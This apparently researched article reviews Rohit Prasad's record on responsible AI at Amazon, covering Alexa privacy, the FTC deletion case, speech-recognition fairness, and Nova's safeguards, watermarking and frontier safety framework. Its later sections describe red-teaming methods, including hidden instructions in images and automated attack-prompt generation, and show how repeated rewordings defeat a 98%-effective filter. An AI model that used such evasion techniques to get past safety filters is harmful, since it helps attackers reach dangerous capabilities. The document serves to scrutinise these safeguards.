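# Rohit Prasad's account of responsible AI practice at Amazon

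## What did Rohit Prasad say would make Alexa trustworthy, and did it hold?

Rohit Prasad is a computer scientist who worked at Amazon from April 2013 to the end of 2025. He joined to work on speech recognition for Alexa, the voice assistant that Amazon launched in November 2014 with its Echo smart speaker, and he became Alexa's head scientist. By 2023 he was also leading the Alexa business, GeekWire reported, and later that year he headed a new group for artificial general intelligence (AGI). That group built Amazon Nova, a family of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that customers can adapt to many tasks. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, announced Prasad's departure in a late-2025 staff memo, which Amazon published. Prasad also joined the board of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. On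 7 October 2026 he became chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, according to KSL's *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO*.

Amazon calls its work on fairness, privacy, safety, accuracy, governance and disclosure "responsible AI." Prasad said little in public about AI safety in that broad sense. Most of his remarks concern Alexa, and he kept returning to the word "trust."

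### Trust, transparency and control

Prasad explained what he meant by trust in December 2019, in the *Rohit Prasad* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman, an AI researcher, asked whether people might want some friction with Alexa, as they have with friends. Prasad answered that friction was healthy as long as there was trust, but that "the bar to earn customer trust for AI is very high", in some sense higher than for a human. Alexa had to behave consistently, understand people accurately and carry out their commands, as well as protect their personal data. He compared this to calling a helpline, where the caller loses trust at once if the person who answers doesn't understand the problem. He thought the effect was about ten times as strong with a machine.

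An assistant that kept every recording private but turned on the wrong light would still fail Prasad's test for trustworthiness. He admitted that such a high bar occasionally frustrated him as a researcher, though as a customer he thought it was right. He left open whether society should judge machines' mistakes more harshly than people's.

Prasad named two privacy principles, transparency and control, and explained both through the product's hardware and settings. A ring of light on the Echo comes on when the device has heard its wake word ("Alexa" by default) and starts sending audio to Amazon, so anyone in the room can see that audio is going out. A physical button disables the microphones. From launch, users could look up individual recordings and delete them, and Amazon later let them do it by voice. The newest control at the time was a setting that kept a user's recordings away from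 human reviewers. Prasad therefore used "transparency" to mean telling users what a product records and does, whereas outside transparency indexes score companies on what they publish about how they build and test their models.

He applied the same rule to features that listen for more than the wake word. Users have to switch on both Follow-Up Mode and Alexa Guard. Follow-Up Mode reopens the microphone after a reply, so someone who has added eggs to a shopping list can add milk without saying the wake word again. Alexa Guard listens for breaking glass or a smoke alarm while the owner is out.

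Fridman also raised the popular story of friends who talk about sweaters for cats and then see advertisements for them. Prasad said that Alexa listens only for the wake word and that the more likely explanation was that it was sweater season. His answer addresses eavesdropping but not what happens to the commands people give on purpose. Washington University in St. Louis reported in 2025 that Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist there, has studied how Amazon infers users' interests from their interactions with smart speakers and then targets advertisements at them. Both accounts can be true, but a user who heard only Prasad's could misunderstand what information is used to target advertisements.

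### The people who listened

Amazon introduced the setting on human review after a press report earlier in 2019 embarrassed the company. It used reviewers because of how speech recognition models are trained. In supervised learning, engineers give a model a recording and its correct transcript. The model produces its own transcript, and training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between the two. A person has to write the correct transcript because the model can't, especially for the recordings it gets wrong, which are the most useful for training.

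Engineers outside Amazon defended the practice when Newcomb (2019) asked about it for the Fortune article *The 'Less Sexy Side' of A.I*. Nico Acosta, of the communications company Twilio, called it normal. Richard Ford, of the security firm Forcepoint, said the best training data came from real use, with barking dogs and people changing their minds. He saw paying volunteers as an alternative but doubted that it would yield realistic enough data. Amazon had begun without customers' recordings, because Alexa had no customers before 2014. Prasad told Fridman that collecting speech from across a room in those years was "extremely hard", and that this data, together with deep learning, cut error rates by a factor of five within six months. That was enough for a launch, but he said in the same interview that the problem was still unsolved.

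A Bloomberg report in April 2019, which Arkansas Online (2019) reprinted at length, made public what reviewing Alexa recordings involved. Seven people who had worked on the programme described a workforce of thousands, in places from Boston to Costa Rica, India and Romania. Two workers in Bucharest said they reviewed up to 1,000 clips per nine-hour shift. Most of the work was dull, such as marking that "Taylor Swift" meant the singer, but two workers believed they had heard a sexual assault. Two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance on such cases, they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere. One person said that each reviewer transcribed as many as 100 recordings a day in which nobody had said the wake word or the device had triggered by accident.

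Amazon replied that it annotated "an extremely small sample" of recordings and that reviewers had no direct access to information identifying a person or account. But Bloomberg saw a screenshot that showed an account number, the user's first name and the device's serial number beside the clips. The report is fairly damaging on user transparency, because Amazon's published material said that it used requests to train its systems but did not say outright that people listened to some of them. The light ring showed owners that audio was leaving the house but not who would hear it.

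Users also had less control in April, when Amazon told Bloomberg that people who opted out of having their recordings used to develop new features might still have them reviewed by hand. By December, the setting Prasad described to Fridman let users opt out of that review too. He deserves some credit for explaining plainly on air why annotation needed humans. He also described a way to rely less on human annotators. If a user interrupts Alexa or repeats a request, that suggests an error, and he said the system was already using such signals to correct millions of utterances in the United States without anyone labelling them.

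### Did deleted recordings stay deleted?

Prasad called the ability to delete any recording at any time a promise. The US government later alleged that Amazon had not kept it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced the case on 31 May 2023, according to the privacy group EPIC (2023). Consumer and children's groups had complained in 2019. The case rested on the FTC Act and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which limits what companies may do with data from children under 13.

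According to the FTC, each Alexa request produced an audio file and a written transcript. When a user asked for deletion, Amazon removed files in some places but kept transcripts elsewhere, in a form it could use to develop products. It did the same when parents asked it to delete a child's recordings, and the transcripts it kept had identifiers linking them to the child's account. More than 800,000 children had their own profiles. Amazon kept their recordings indefinitely by default, although the COPPA rule allows a company to keep such data only as long as it reasonably needs them.

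The FTC made a parallel complaint about location data from the Alexa app. Amazon discovered in early 2018 that it was not fully deleting this data, took its first corrective action in September 2019 and, on the FTC's account, had the problem fully under control only in early 2022. The FTC also alleged that for at least a year Amazon gave 30,000 employees access to voice recordings, though many had no business need for them. It quoted Amazon's marketing claim that "Alexa and Echo devices provide transparency and control", which uses the same words as Prasad's two principles.

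The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* announced the final terms, which the law firm Constantine Cannon (2023) dated to 19 July 2023. Amazon had to pay the penalty, delete child profiles unused for 18 months unless a parent objected, honour requests to delete voice and location data, and stop misrepresenting how it kept and deleted that data. According to the FTC's summary, Amazon also may not use data to create or improve a product once a customer has told it to delete the data.

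Amazon disputed the claims and denied breaking the law. It said it had consulted the FTC before launching Alexa for children. It said it kept recordings until parents deleted them so that parents could see how their children used the device, and so that Amazon could provide and improve its services. It also said users could delete recordings and transcripts, have them deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save any.

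Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. The government's central charge was that Amazon kept transcripts after deletion requests, and Amazon's statement describes its controls in 2023 without addressing what happened to earlier requests. If the charge is right, the promise failed in a way no customer could have noticed, because a person who presses "delete" sees the recording disappear from a list but cannot search Amazon's other databases. Prasad gave his assurance during the period covered by the government's complaint, which began in May 2018 or earlier. Neither agency's account mentions him, and I would not infer anything from them about what he knew.

 

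### The end of local processing

On 28 March 2025 Amazon removed a control called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which had let some Echo owners keep their spoken commands on the device, where the speech was turned into text. Amazon told customers by email that it was ending the setting because it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud" (The Washington Times, 2025). According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, the setting worked on only three devices, in the United States and in English, and Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used it. Amazon moved those customers to "Don't save recordings", which sends audio to the cloud and deletes it after processing.

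Reid (2025), in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon*, pointed out that Amazon made a second change at the same time, removing Voice ID, the feature that tells members of a household apart, for anyone who chose not to save recordings. Those users also lost the personal functions that relied on it, such as individual calendars.

Amazon's technical reason is plausible, since a small speaker can't run a large language model. Iqbal accepted this when he spoke to WashU, but argued that other designs, such as Apple's, give users more control over what leaves the device. He also thought Amazon had been too vague about what happens to the recordings, and that "the lack of transparency results in a lack of trust".

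The controls Prasad listed in 2019, which were the light ring, the mute button and deletion, all remained. He had said that audio streams to the cloud after the wake word, and had never offered local processing of commands. His general principle held up less well. He had told Fridman that "the more control you give customers, the better it is for everyone", and that a society growing more comfortable with sharing data still had to respect the people who weren't. The 0.03% were presumably those people. The decision was Amazon's, and there is no public sign that Prasad, who by then ran the AGI group, made it.

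### Soft voices and unequal errors

The other half of Prasad's idea of trust was accuracy, which differs from speaker to speaker. In a 2021 interview with VentureBeat, he said that fairness problems "become very individualized". His example was a person with a soft voice, of any age or gender, who struggles to wake Alexa. He suggested "adaptive thresholding" as one remedy.

A wake-word detector scores each snippet of sound for how closely it resembles the wake word, and the device wakes when the score passes a threshold. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 0.8 and two people each say "Alexa" 100 times. The device wakes 98 times for the person with a loud voice and 70 times for the person with a soft one, and the television sets it off twice a week. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the soft-voiced person's count to 90, but it also raises false activations to 12 a week. An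 adaptive threshold is meant to reduce this tradeoff by dropping to 0.6 only in some conditions, such as when the room is quiet. If three of the ten extra false activations happen in quiet rooms, the weekly total is five, but the soft-voiced person gets no help while the television is on.

Each false activation also sends Amazon a piece of conversation that nobody meant to send. Fairness to quiet speakers therefore conflicts with the household's privacy, though Prasad didn't spell this out. He did tell Fridman that detection is hard because "Alexa" shares sounds with "I like" and "Alex", and because the device should not wake when someone says "I love my Alexa".

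Prasad's focus on individuals catches people whom group averages miss, but it explains much less about errors that follow group lines, for which there is good evidence. In a 2020 study, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers, including Amazon's, on 19.8 hours of interviews with Black and white Americans, matched by age and gender. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. The average rate across the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, which suggests that it comes from how the systems process sound rather than from differences in vocabulary or grammar. The result can't be applied directly to Alexa, because the researchers couldn't determine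 whether Alexa used the Amazon service they had tested. The companies don't disclose this, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers*.

Later work has added evidence without settling that question. *Decoding disparities* (2024) tested two Amazon transcription services on conversations between nurses and Black and white patients at home. The general service had the lowest overall error rate of the systems tested, but it still averaged 59%. Its error rate reached 86% on utterances under five words. Much of that came from assigning correct words to the wrong speaker, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds for a product that runs on short commands.

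*OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues, 2026) examined a Spanish wake-word system from the telecoms company Telefónica. It used the F1 score, which combines missed calls and false activations and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The baseline scored 0.986 for men and 0.983 for women, and the widest gap, between age groups, was 0.013. Hiding random bands of sound frequencies during training cut the age gap to 0.005, without giving the model any information about the speakers. These differences are small, and the test had 47 speakers, none under 21. As López and colleagues point out, F1 also doesn't show whether a group's errors are missed calls or false activations, which are the two errors that Prasad's threshold trades against each other.

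Error rates also don't measure how users respond to the errors. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects in four places. Most said they had to keep adjusting to get voice technology to work, and some blamed themselves for its failures even though they recognised that nobody had designed it for them. Unlike Prasad's helpline caller, who gives up at once, these people changed how they spoke and carried on. But Liang and Wassink recruited regular users, so the sample was unlikely to include anyone who had given up. Prasad had experienced a mild version of the problem himself. He told Fridman that with his Indian accent, both people and Alexa confused his N and M.

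Prasad also told VentureBeat about bias in Alexa's knowledge graphs, the databases it uses for facts about people, places and things. Software builds these graphs automatically, so they can absorb generalisations such as "nurses are women". He said the team had worked "incredibly hard" to reduce these biases and that the work was at an early stage, but he gave no figures.

### Guardrails in a shared room

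Prasad argued that Alexa needed guardrails (filters or rules that block unwanted inputs and outputs) because an Echo usually sits where children and guests can hear it. In the Alexa Prize, university teams competed to build chatbots that could hold a 20-minute conversation, and Amazon's customers could talk to the entries. When Fridman asked about swearing and arguments, Prasad described a filter that blocked some topics and considered context as well as keywords, because the same word can be harmless or offensive. A customer who said "let's chat" first heard a message that a university's bot was about to answer.

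Alexa Answers, which Amazon launched in 2019, was a harder test because any customer could write a reply for Alexa to read out. Amazon had promised automatic and manual checks, but VentureBeat's analyses found that untrue, misleading and offensive material had reached millions of users. Asked about this in 2021, Prasad conceded that Amazon had "a lot of work" to do on guardrails and on ranking answers, and said it had to respect the different ages and ethnicities in a home.

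In June 2022, at an Amazon conference in Las Vegas, Prasad showed a video in which Alexa read a story to a child in the voice of the child's dead grandmother. The system could imitate the voice from less than a minute of audio. Critics objected that the dead cannot consent to being imitated and that fraudsters could use the technique to impersonate living relatives.

By September 2023, Amazon was rebuilding Alexa around a large language model, which changed the accuracy problem. Albergotti (2023), in *Alexa, will generative AI make you more useful?*, asked Prasad whether the new version made things up. Prasad replied that all such models "still hallucinate a bit" because they work by predicting the next piece of text, and that Amazon had taken "extreme steps" to ground this one in the facts of the user's home. If a user says it's hot, a chatbot in a browser might suggest the beach, but Alexa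 should account for the home's thermostat and offer to turn the temperature down five degrees.

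## What safeguards does Amazon describe for Nova, and how does its watermarking work?

Amazon launched Nova on 3 December 2024 at re:Invent, its annual cloud conference in Las Vegas. Prasad talked about performance and price. In Amazon's press release, he said the company had about 1,000 generative AI applications under way and knew what developers were struggling with. He said Nova offered "meaningful progress on latency, cost-effectiveness, customization" and other practical matters. He also told a reporter that Amazon would compete on price and capabilities.

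According to Reuters' *Amazon announces new slate of AI models*, it was Andy Jassy who raised safety, emphasising that Canvas, the new image generator, would include watermarking so that people used it responsibly. The press release made a stronger claim, that watermarking "allows the source of an image to always be traced", but didn't attribute it to any executive. Prasad led the group that produced the technical reports on Nova, so he is responsible for the work, but the wording isn't necessarily his.

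### Training the models

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), Amazon's technical report, lists eight headings for the company's responsible AI work: fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. It defines transparency as helping people "make informed choices about their engagement with an AI system", which is close to what Prasad meant by the word when he talked about Alexa. Amazon says it turned the headings into detailed design objectives, but the report doesn't include those objectives, so a reader can't tell what a model had to achieve before release.

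Nova's safeguards begin with the training data, which Amazon says it curated, removing or de-identifying some kinds of personal information "when feasible". Amazon describes the sources only by type, such as licensed or publicly available data.

Amazon then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample conversations, and included samples in several languages that reflected its responsible AI objectives. It ran studies of helpfulness and harmfulness to decide on the mix of samples, presumably because a model trained on too many refusals starts to refuse ordinary questions.

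The next stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Amazon added a reward model just for responsible AI. With a separate score, a fluent and useful answer can still lose points for being harmful.

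Canvas and Reel, the video generator, may have had less of this training. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, publishes "service cards" that describe each model's intended uses and limits. AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025) and AWS's *Amazon Nova Reel* (2025) mention supervised fine-tuning but not human preferences when describing how the models were trained. If those descriptions are complete, these two models rely more on the filters around them than Nova's text models do.

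### Red teaming

Amazon tested the models on public benchmarks and its own sets of prompts, but it acknowledges that such tests mostly measure how a model handles openly harmful requests. To see how the models respond when people disguise their intent, it used red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Its staff developed more than 300 attack techniques and tried them alone and in combination, for example by hiding a harmful instruction inside an innocent-looking picture. When an attack exposed a weakness, Amazon added similar examples to later rounds of training.

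Amazon also automated part of the work with a method called FLIRT. Human testers supply a few "seed" prompts that may break a rule, and a language model writes similar ones. Nova answers these new prompts, and those that produce a prohibited answer become seeds for the next round. Amazon also used the method to look for false refusals.

Outside firms and academics did the rest, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*:

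- ActiveFence, a content moderation company, wrote over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories.
- Deloitte asked 30 questions about biology that could bear on biological weapons, then followed up on the answers that looked worrying.
- The Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran automated tests on 39 hazardous chemicals. It also put 1,810 prompts to the model about the hazard ratings of 362 common ones.
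- Nemesys Insights, which assesses national security risks, had eight experts work in two teams on two scenarios about radioactive or nuclear material, over a six-hour planning cycle.

This was a serious programme, but almost all the numbers Amazon gives show how much testing it did, not what the tests found. Amazon doesn't report how many of the 9,700 prompts succeeded, how many of the 30 biology answers would have helped an attacker, or whether the experts planned better with the model than without it. For Nova Premier, the most capable of the first Nova models, Amazon (2025) repeated the exercise with new material, such as sabotage at a nuclear plant and alternative names for dangerous chemicals, and this time concluded that the model stayed below the danger thresholds in the company's safety framework.

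### Filters on prompts and outputs

Once a model is in use, separate filters check what goes in and what comes out. Canvas handles a request in this order, according to AWS:

1. The customer sends a text prompt, perhaps with a reference image.
2. A filter checks the prompt. If it finds a problem, the customer gets an error message and no image.
3. If the prompt passes, the model generates an image.
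4. More filters check the image.
5. If the image passes too, the customer receives it.

Reel works the same way, and customers can't switch off or adjust the filters on either model. Amazon calls this moderation its first and last line of defence. Filters have a practical advantage over training because engineers can update them quickly after learning of a new attack.

Here AWS does publish results, from tests it ran in 2025 or earlier:

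| Test | Canvas | Reel 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked | 98.8% of about 3,000 | 96.4% of about 1,300 |
| Toxic content blocked | 98.1% of about 3,000 | 95.8% of about 3,400 |
| Biased or hateful outputs blocked | 97.3% | 95.2% |
| Harmless prompts allowed | 98.1% | 92.1% |

On these figures, about 36 harmful prompts got past Canvas's filters and about 47 got past Reel's. Reel refused roughly one harmless prompt in 13, compared with one in 53 for Canvas. Reel's filters therefore did worse on both harmful and harmless prompts, although the two models had different test sets.

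I think all these numbers are somewhat optimistic. Amazon assembled the harmful prompts and doesn't say how many were worded to hide their purpose. The harmless ones were common nouns, short phrases and, for Canvas, strings of up to three words from a public set of photo captions. A real customer is more likely to have trouble with something like a medical illustration or a swimwear advertisement, which these tests would barely cover.

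AWS also gives figures on bias for Canvas, whereas Prasad gave none when he talked about stereotypes in Alexa's knowledge graphs. When prompts for retail images called for a face but didn't mention gender, Canvas produced women 52% of the time and men 48%. The gender disparity was under 5% for each of 14 occupations, including chief executive, judge and cashier. AWS gives no such figures for age or skin colour. It says Canvas and Reel have safeguards "to deter" images of famous people, but doesn't say how often the safeguards work.

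AWS describes safety as a responsibility it shares with customers. Companies that build an application on Canvas have to test the whole application themselves, and they can add more filters through a product called Bedrock Guardrails.

### What happens to prompts

Amazon's promises about data depend on where a person uses Nova. Most business customers use it through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers other companies' models. Amazon said in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that Bedrock doesn't store or review prompts and outputs, share them between customers, or use them to train its models. AWS adds that its checks for abuse are fully automated, so no employee sees the content. Those checks include scanning uploaded images for child sexual abuse material, which AWS may report to the authorities. This policy is much stricter than Alexa's in 2019,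 when thousands of workers listened to recordings.

The public website nova.amazon.com, where individuals can try some of the models, has different rules. Amazon stores users' conversations there and uses them to "develop, and improve our services, including artificial intelligence models", according to the company's answers in the *Amazon Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The Stanford researchers noted that Amazon had not made clear whether "improve" meant training.

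The same question therefore gets very different treatment in the two services. Even the Bedrock promise covers only what Amazon does. A company that builds a chatbot on Bedrock can log every prompt in its own storage, and its users would need to read that company's privacy policy to find out.

### How the watermark works

Before Nova, Amazon put an invisible watermark in images made by its Titan Image Generator model, and an AWS executive tied this to the voluntary commitments Amazon made at the White House in July 2023, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients*.

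Canvas and Reel are diffusion models, which start from random values and turn them into a picture that fits the prompt. Amazon says it adds the watermark during generation, so customers shouldn't receive an unmarked copy. Its technical report doesn't explain how the watermark is encoded. An invisible watermark generally shifts many pixel values by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can find statistically.

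Reel puts the watermark in every frame, so a still taken from a video should carry it too. Amazon says the video watermark survives H.264, a common compression format. Compression shrinks a file by discarding detail that viewers won't miss, which can remove an invisible watermark. Amazon also says it strengthened the watermark against rotation, resizing, flipping and colour inversion, but it doesn't report how often detection succeeds after any of these.

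To check a file, a user gives it to Amazon's detector, which looks for the pattern and returns a confidence score. Amazon says the score reflects how much someone has edited the content. When AWS introduced the detector for Titan, it warned that confidence may be low if the image has been modified. A low score is hard to interpret because it might come from a heavily edited Canvas image or from a photograph that resembles the pattern.

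It is also unclear who has been able to run the detector on Nova's output. Amazon promised in its technical report to release an API (a way for other software to call the detector) soon after launch so that "anyone" could check. In the 2025 service cards, AWS says a detection solution exists, but its link for details of the Canvas one goes to the announcement about Titan. In August 2026, AWS's documentation still described a detection page and a preview API for Titan images. Barking Iguana's *Proving Where AI Content Came From*, a developer's blog post written partly with a language model, claims that AWS documents no way to run the detector. The Titan documentation makes that doubtful as a general claim, but it doesn't show that the public could check images from Canvas.

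### What content credentials add

Amazon also attaches a second kind of mark, content credentials, which are signed metadata stored in the picture's file that record how it was made. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee Amazon joined in September 2024. For a Canvas image, the credentials name the model, the platform and the type of task, such as generating a new picture or editing an old one. Amazon later added them to Reel videos, but only those generated with version 1.1 from 17 June 2025 onwards, according to AWS News Feed's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Nova Reel 1.1* (2025).

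Anyone can read the credentials with a free public tool, without Amazon's help. They also carry more information than the watermark, which only links a file to Amazon's models. But they are easy to lose, because a publisher's ordinary cropping and recompression can strip the metadata, as Barking Iguana points out. The watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the pixels. It makes sense to use both, since an image that has lost its credentials may still carry the watermark.

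### What a detection result can prove

Even a good detector can mislead people when few of the images they check come from Amazon's models. Suppose a newspaper checks 10,000 submitted images, of which Canvas made 100. If the detector finds 95% of the Canvas images and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 95 images correctly and 99 of the other 9,900 incorrectly. Slightly more than half of the flagged images will be false alarms.

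If *p* is the share of images that Canvas made, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In the example, 49% of flags are correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 90%. If Canvas had made half of the images the newspaper checks, 99% of flags would be correct even at the original false-positive rate.

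Amazon gives no false-positive rate in its technical report or the two service cards. The rate could be far below 1%, and users can require a higher confidence score before accepting a result. But with a stricter cutoff, the detector misses more of the edited images, the same tradeoff Alexa's wake-word detector has with soft voices.

A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the detector recognises only Amazon's own watermark. AWS's Chinese-language announcement, *Titan Image Generator 水印检测*, explains that the tool reports finding no watermark when someone uploads an image that Titan didn't make. If 2,000 of the newspaper's other images came from rival companies' generators, the detector would clear nearly all of them, and about a fifth of the images it cleared would be AI-made.

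The launch press release therefore went too far in claiming that watermarking lets people "always" trace an image's source, and Amazon's own warning about modified images contradicts that claim. A confident match is decent evidence that Amazon's model made an image, but a failure to match gives very little information about where the image came from.

### The end of Canvas and Reel

Amazon no longer offers either model. According to *Model lifecycle*, AWS moved Canvas to "Legacy" status on 30 March 2026 and set 30 September as its last day. Reel ended on the same date, and requests to it now fail, according to AWS's *Nova Reel*.

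The closures were part of a wider cutback. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported that Amazon had stopped prioritising Premier, Omni, Canvas and Reel to put its resources into a single new frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability. A team called Frontier Model Research, led by the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, took on the work. Its first model to launch after the closures was Ergo, which Amazon (2026) introduced on 1 December for writing software and carrying out multi-step tasks. Ergo is an open-weights model, which means customers can download it and run it themselves. Amazon doesn't present it as a replacement for Canvas or Reel.

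Customers who want to generate images on Bedrock now have to use other companies' models. Barking Iguana says the documentation for these models describes no built-in watermark or credentials, and advises developers to log each image as they create it. The pictures and videos that Canvas and Reel made over nearly two years are still in circulation, and their watermarks are useful only while Amazon keeps a working detector.

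## What did Amazon promise governments about AI safety, and what did it then publish?

On 21 July 2023, Amazon and six other AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments at the Biden White House, including a promise to watermark images. Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS, represented Amazon, and Prasad had no visible part in the event.

### The White House commitments

The eight commitments fall into five groups:

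| Kind | What Amazon promised | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team new models before release, using staff and outside experts, and share information about risks with governments and other companies | Only as far as Amazon publishes the tests |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and encourage outsiders to report flaws | They can see a reporting scheme, but not how well Amazon guards the weights |
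| Watermarking | Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | Yes, with a working detector |
| Public reporting | Publish new models' abilities, limits and suitable uses | Yes |
| Research | Study bias, privacy and other social risks, and apply AI to major problems such as disease | They can read the papers, but Amazon promised no particular amount of work |

The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the systems on the market in July 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Amazon's own Titan. Nova Premier almost certainly counts, but a small, cheap model might not.

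The commitments had no legal force of their own. They set no penalties, and no agency had the job of checking them. If a company broke a public promise, the FTC could still use its powers against deceptive business practices, as it did in the Alexa case.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. That order was separate from the companies' promises, which they intended to keep until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Although Biden's administration had asked for the promises, its departure therefore didn't formally release Amazon from them.

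### From Seoul to a written framework

In October 2023, Amazon again described its testing, security and vulnerability reporting, this time for the first international AI safety summit, in Britain, according to *AI Safety Summit*, a summary in the policy database AGORA. It made a more specific promise at the next summit, in Seoul, where it was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. These were also voluntary. Each company agreed to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable, explain what it would do if a model reached that level, and publish a framework covering both by the Paris summit in February 2025. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't bring the risk back below its threshold.

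Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in time for Paris. It sets a "critical capability threshold" in each of three areas:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: the model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" one.
- Offensive cyber operations: the model enables a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
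- Automated AI research: the model replaces human researchers and fully automates the making of frontier models that pose severe risks, for example by speeding up work on weapons.

For weapons and hacking, the model's help must also go materially beyond what people can get from public research or existing tools.

Amazon tests models during training and before release, using automated benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies. An uplift study measures how much a model helps with a task by comparing a group that uses the model with a group that doesn't. Amazon first runs a "maximal capability" evaluation, which measures the most a model can do, and later evaluates the safeguards around it.

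If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports this to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and Amazon's lawyers. Senior leaders approve the safeguards, review the evidence that they work and decide whether to release the model, and nobody outside Amazon has a vote. The framework names no individuals, but Prasad was the senior vice president in charge of Nova until the end of 2025, so a report about a Nova model would presumably have gone to him.

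Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, which made the first review due by February 2026. Its staff still cited the 2025 edition in a January 2026 report, and it is unclear whether Amazon has revised it since.

### How much depends on "appropriate safeguards"

Amazon can still sell a model that crosses a threshold if it adds "appropriate safeguards". It doesn't say how much remaining risk is acceptable. The closest it comes is an example of safeguards that prevent malicious users from reliably getting the dangerous ability out of the model.

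Suppose a filter blocks 98% of requests for weapons instructions. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings, each with an independent 2% chance of success, has an 87% chance of getting at least one past it. Under the framework, Amazon could call this filter appropriate because a single attempt rarely works, or inadequate because a patient attacker usually succeeds.

Amazon left the phrase open, so when a model crosses a threshold, Amazon reviews it internally against a standard it can set at the time. There is a reasonable case for leaving it open, since nobody in early 2025 knew which safeguards would work on models that didn't exist yet. Amazon did commit to testing the safeguards, and it specified who must approve them.

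Which existing tools count in the comparison is also open to interpretation. Amazon gives internet search as an example, but if a rival's chatbot counts too, the threshold rises whenever competitors release better models. Amazon could then release a model in 2026 that it would have held back in 2025, without changing the framework.

Amazon promises only to hold back a model's deployment, and the framework's main statements of this promise refer specifically to public deployment. Amazon also says it will tighten security around any model that crosses a threshold, which helps prevent theft. But it doesn't promise to stop training that model or to keep its own staff from using it, whereas the Seoul wording covered development as well. This gap matters most for automated research, because a company can use a model that replaces its researchers without selling it.

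### The evaluation of Nova Premier

Amazon released Nova Premier on 30 April 2025 and published a full evaluation in July. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the model was below all three thresholds and "safe for public release". Amazon employees wrote the paper, but Prasad wasn't one of them.

The biology results are more worrying than that conclusion suggests. On a benchmark that asks models to find the error in a laboratory procedure, Premier scored 48%, up from 34% for the earlier Nova Pro. Nemesys Insights then gave Premier 120 biology prompts, and three experts independently scored each answer. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 78 directly. It directly answered 44 (61%) of the prompts that the experts had labelled as ones it should definitely not answer. The direct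 answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

Nemesys concluded that Premier "routinely displayed" an ability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross the threshold for biological weapons. That is compatible with Amazon's verdict, since accurate answers don't show that a novice could build and use a weapon. But the exercise couldn't rule that out either. Nemesys scored the model's answers and did not compare people who had the model with people who didn't, so this was not an uplift study as the framework defines it.

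Amazon tested Premier's hacking ability with 40 "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden string. Premier outperformed Nova Pro on cybersecurity knowledge but not on the puzzles. Amazon's security staff also tried to get Premier to write malware that evades detection and find flaws in old versions of open-source software. They judged it below the threshold, and the paper names no outside reviewer for this area.

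In one puzzle, Premier planned an attack on a program that rebuilds Python objects from stored data, but Amazon's content filters stopped it before it produced working code. In others, it described the right method but never finished, which Krishna and colleagues thought was probably due to safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. A maximal capability evaluation is supposed to measure what a model could do without its safeguards, so if they are right, the scores understate Premier's capability.

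METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, raised a similar concern when it reviewed the tests of automated research. The tests used RE-Bench, a set of realistic machine learning problems. In one, Premier had to repair a language model after someone had corrupted its embeddings, the numbers it uses to represent pieces of text. Premier worked out the model's hidden dimensions from error messages, then submitted a file that crashed when scored. METR rescored six tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference answer. It agreed that Premier was below the threshold, but recommended repeating some other tests with the filters off.

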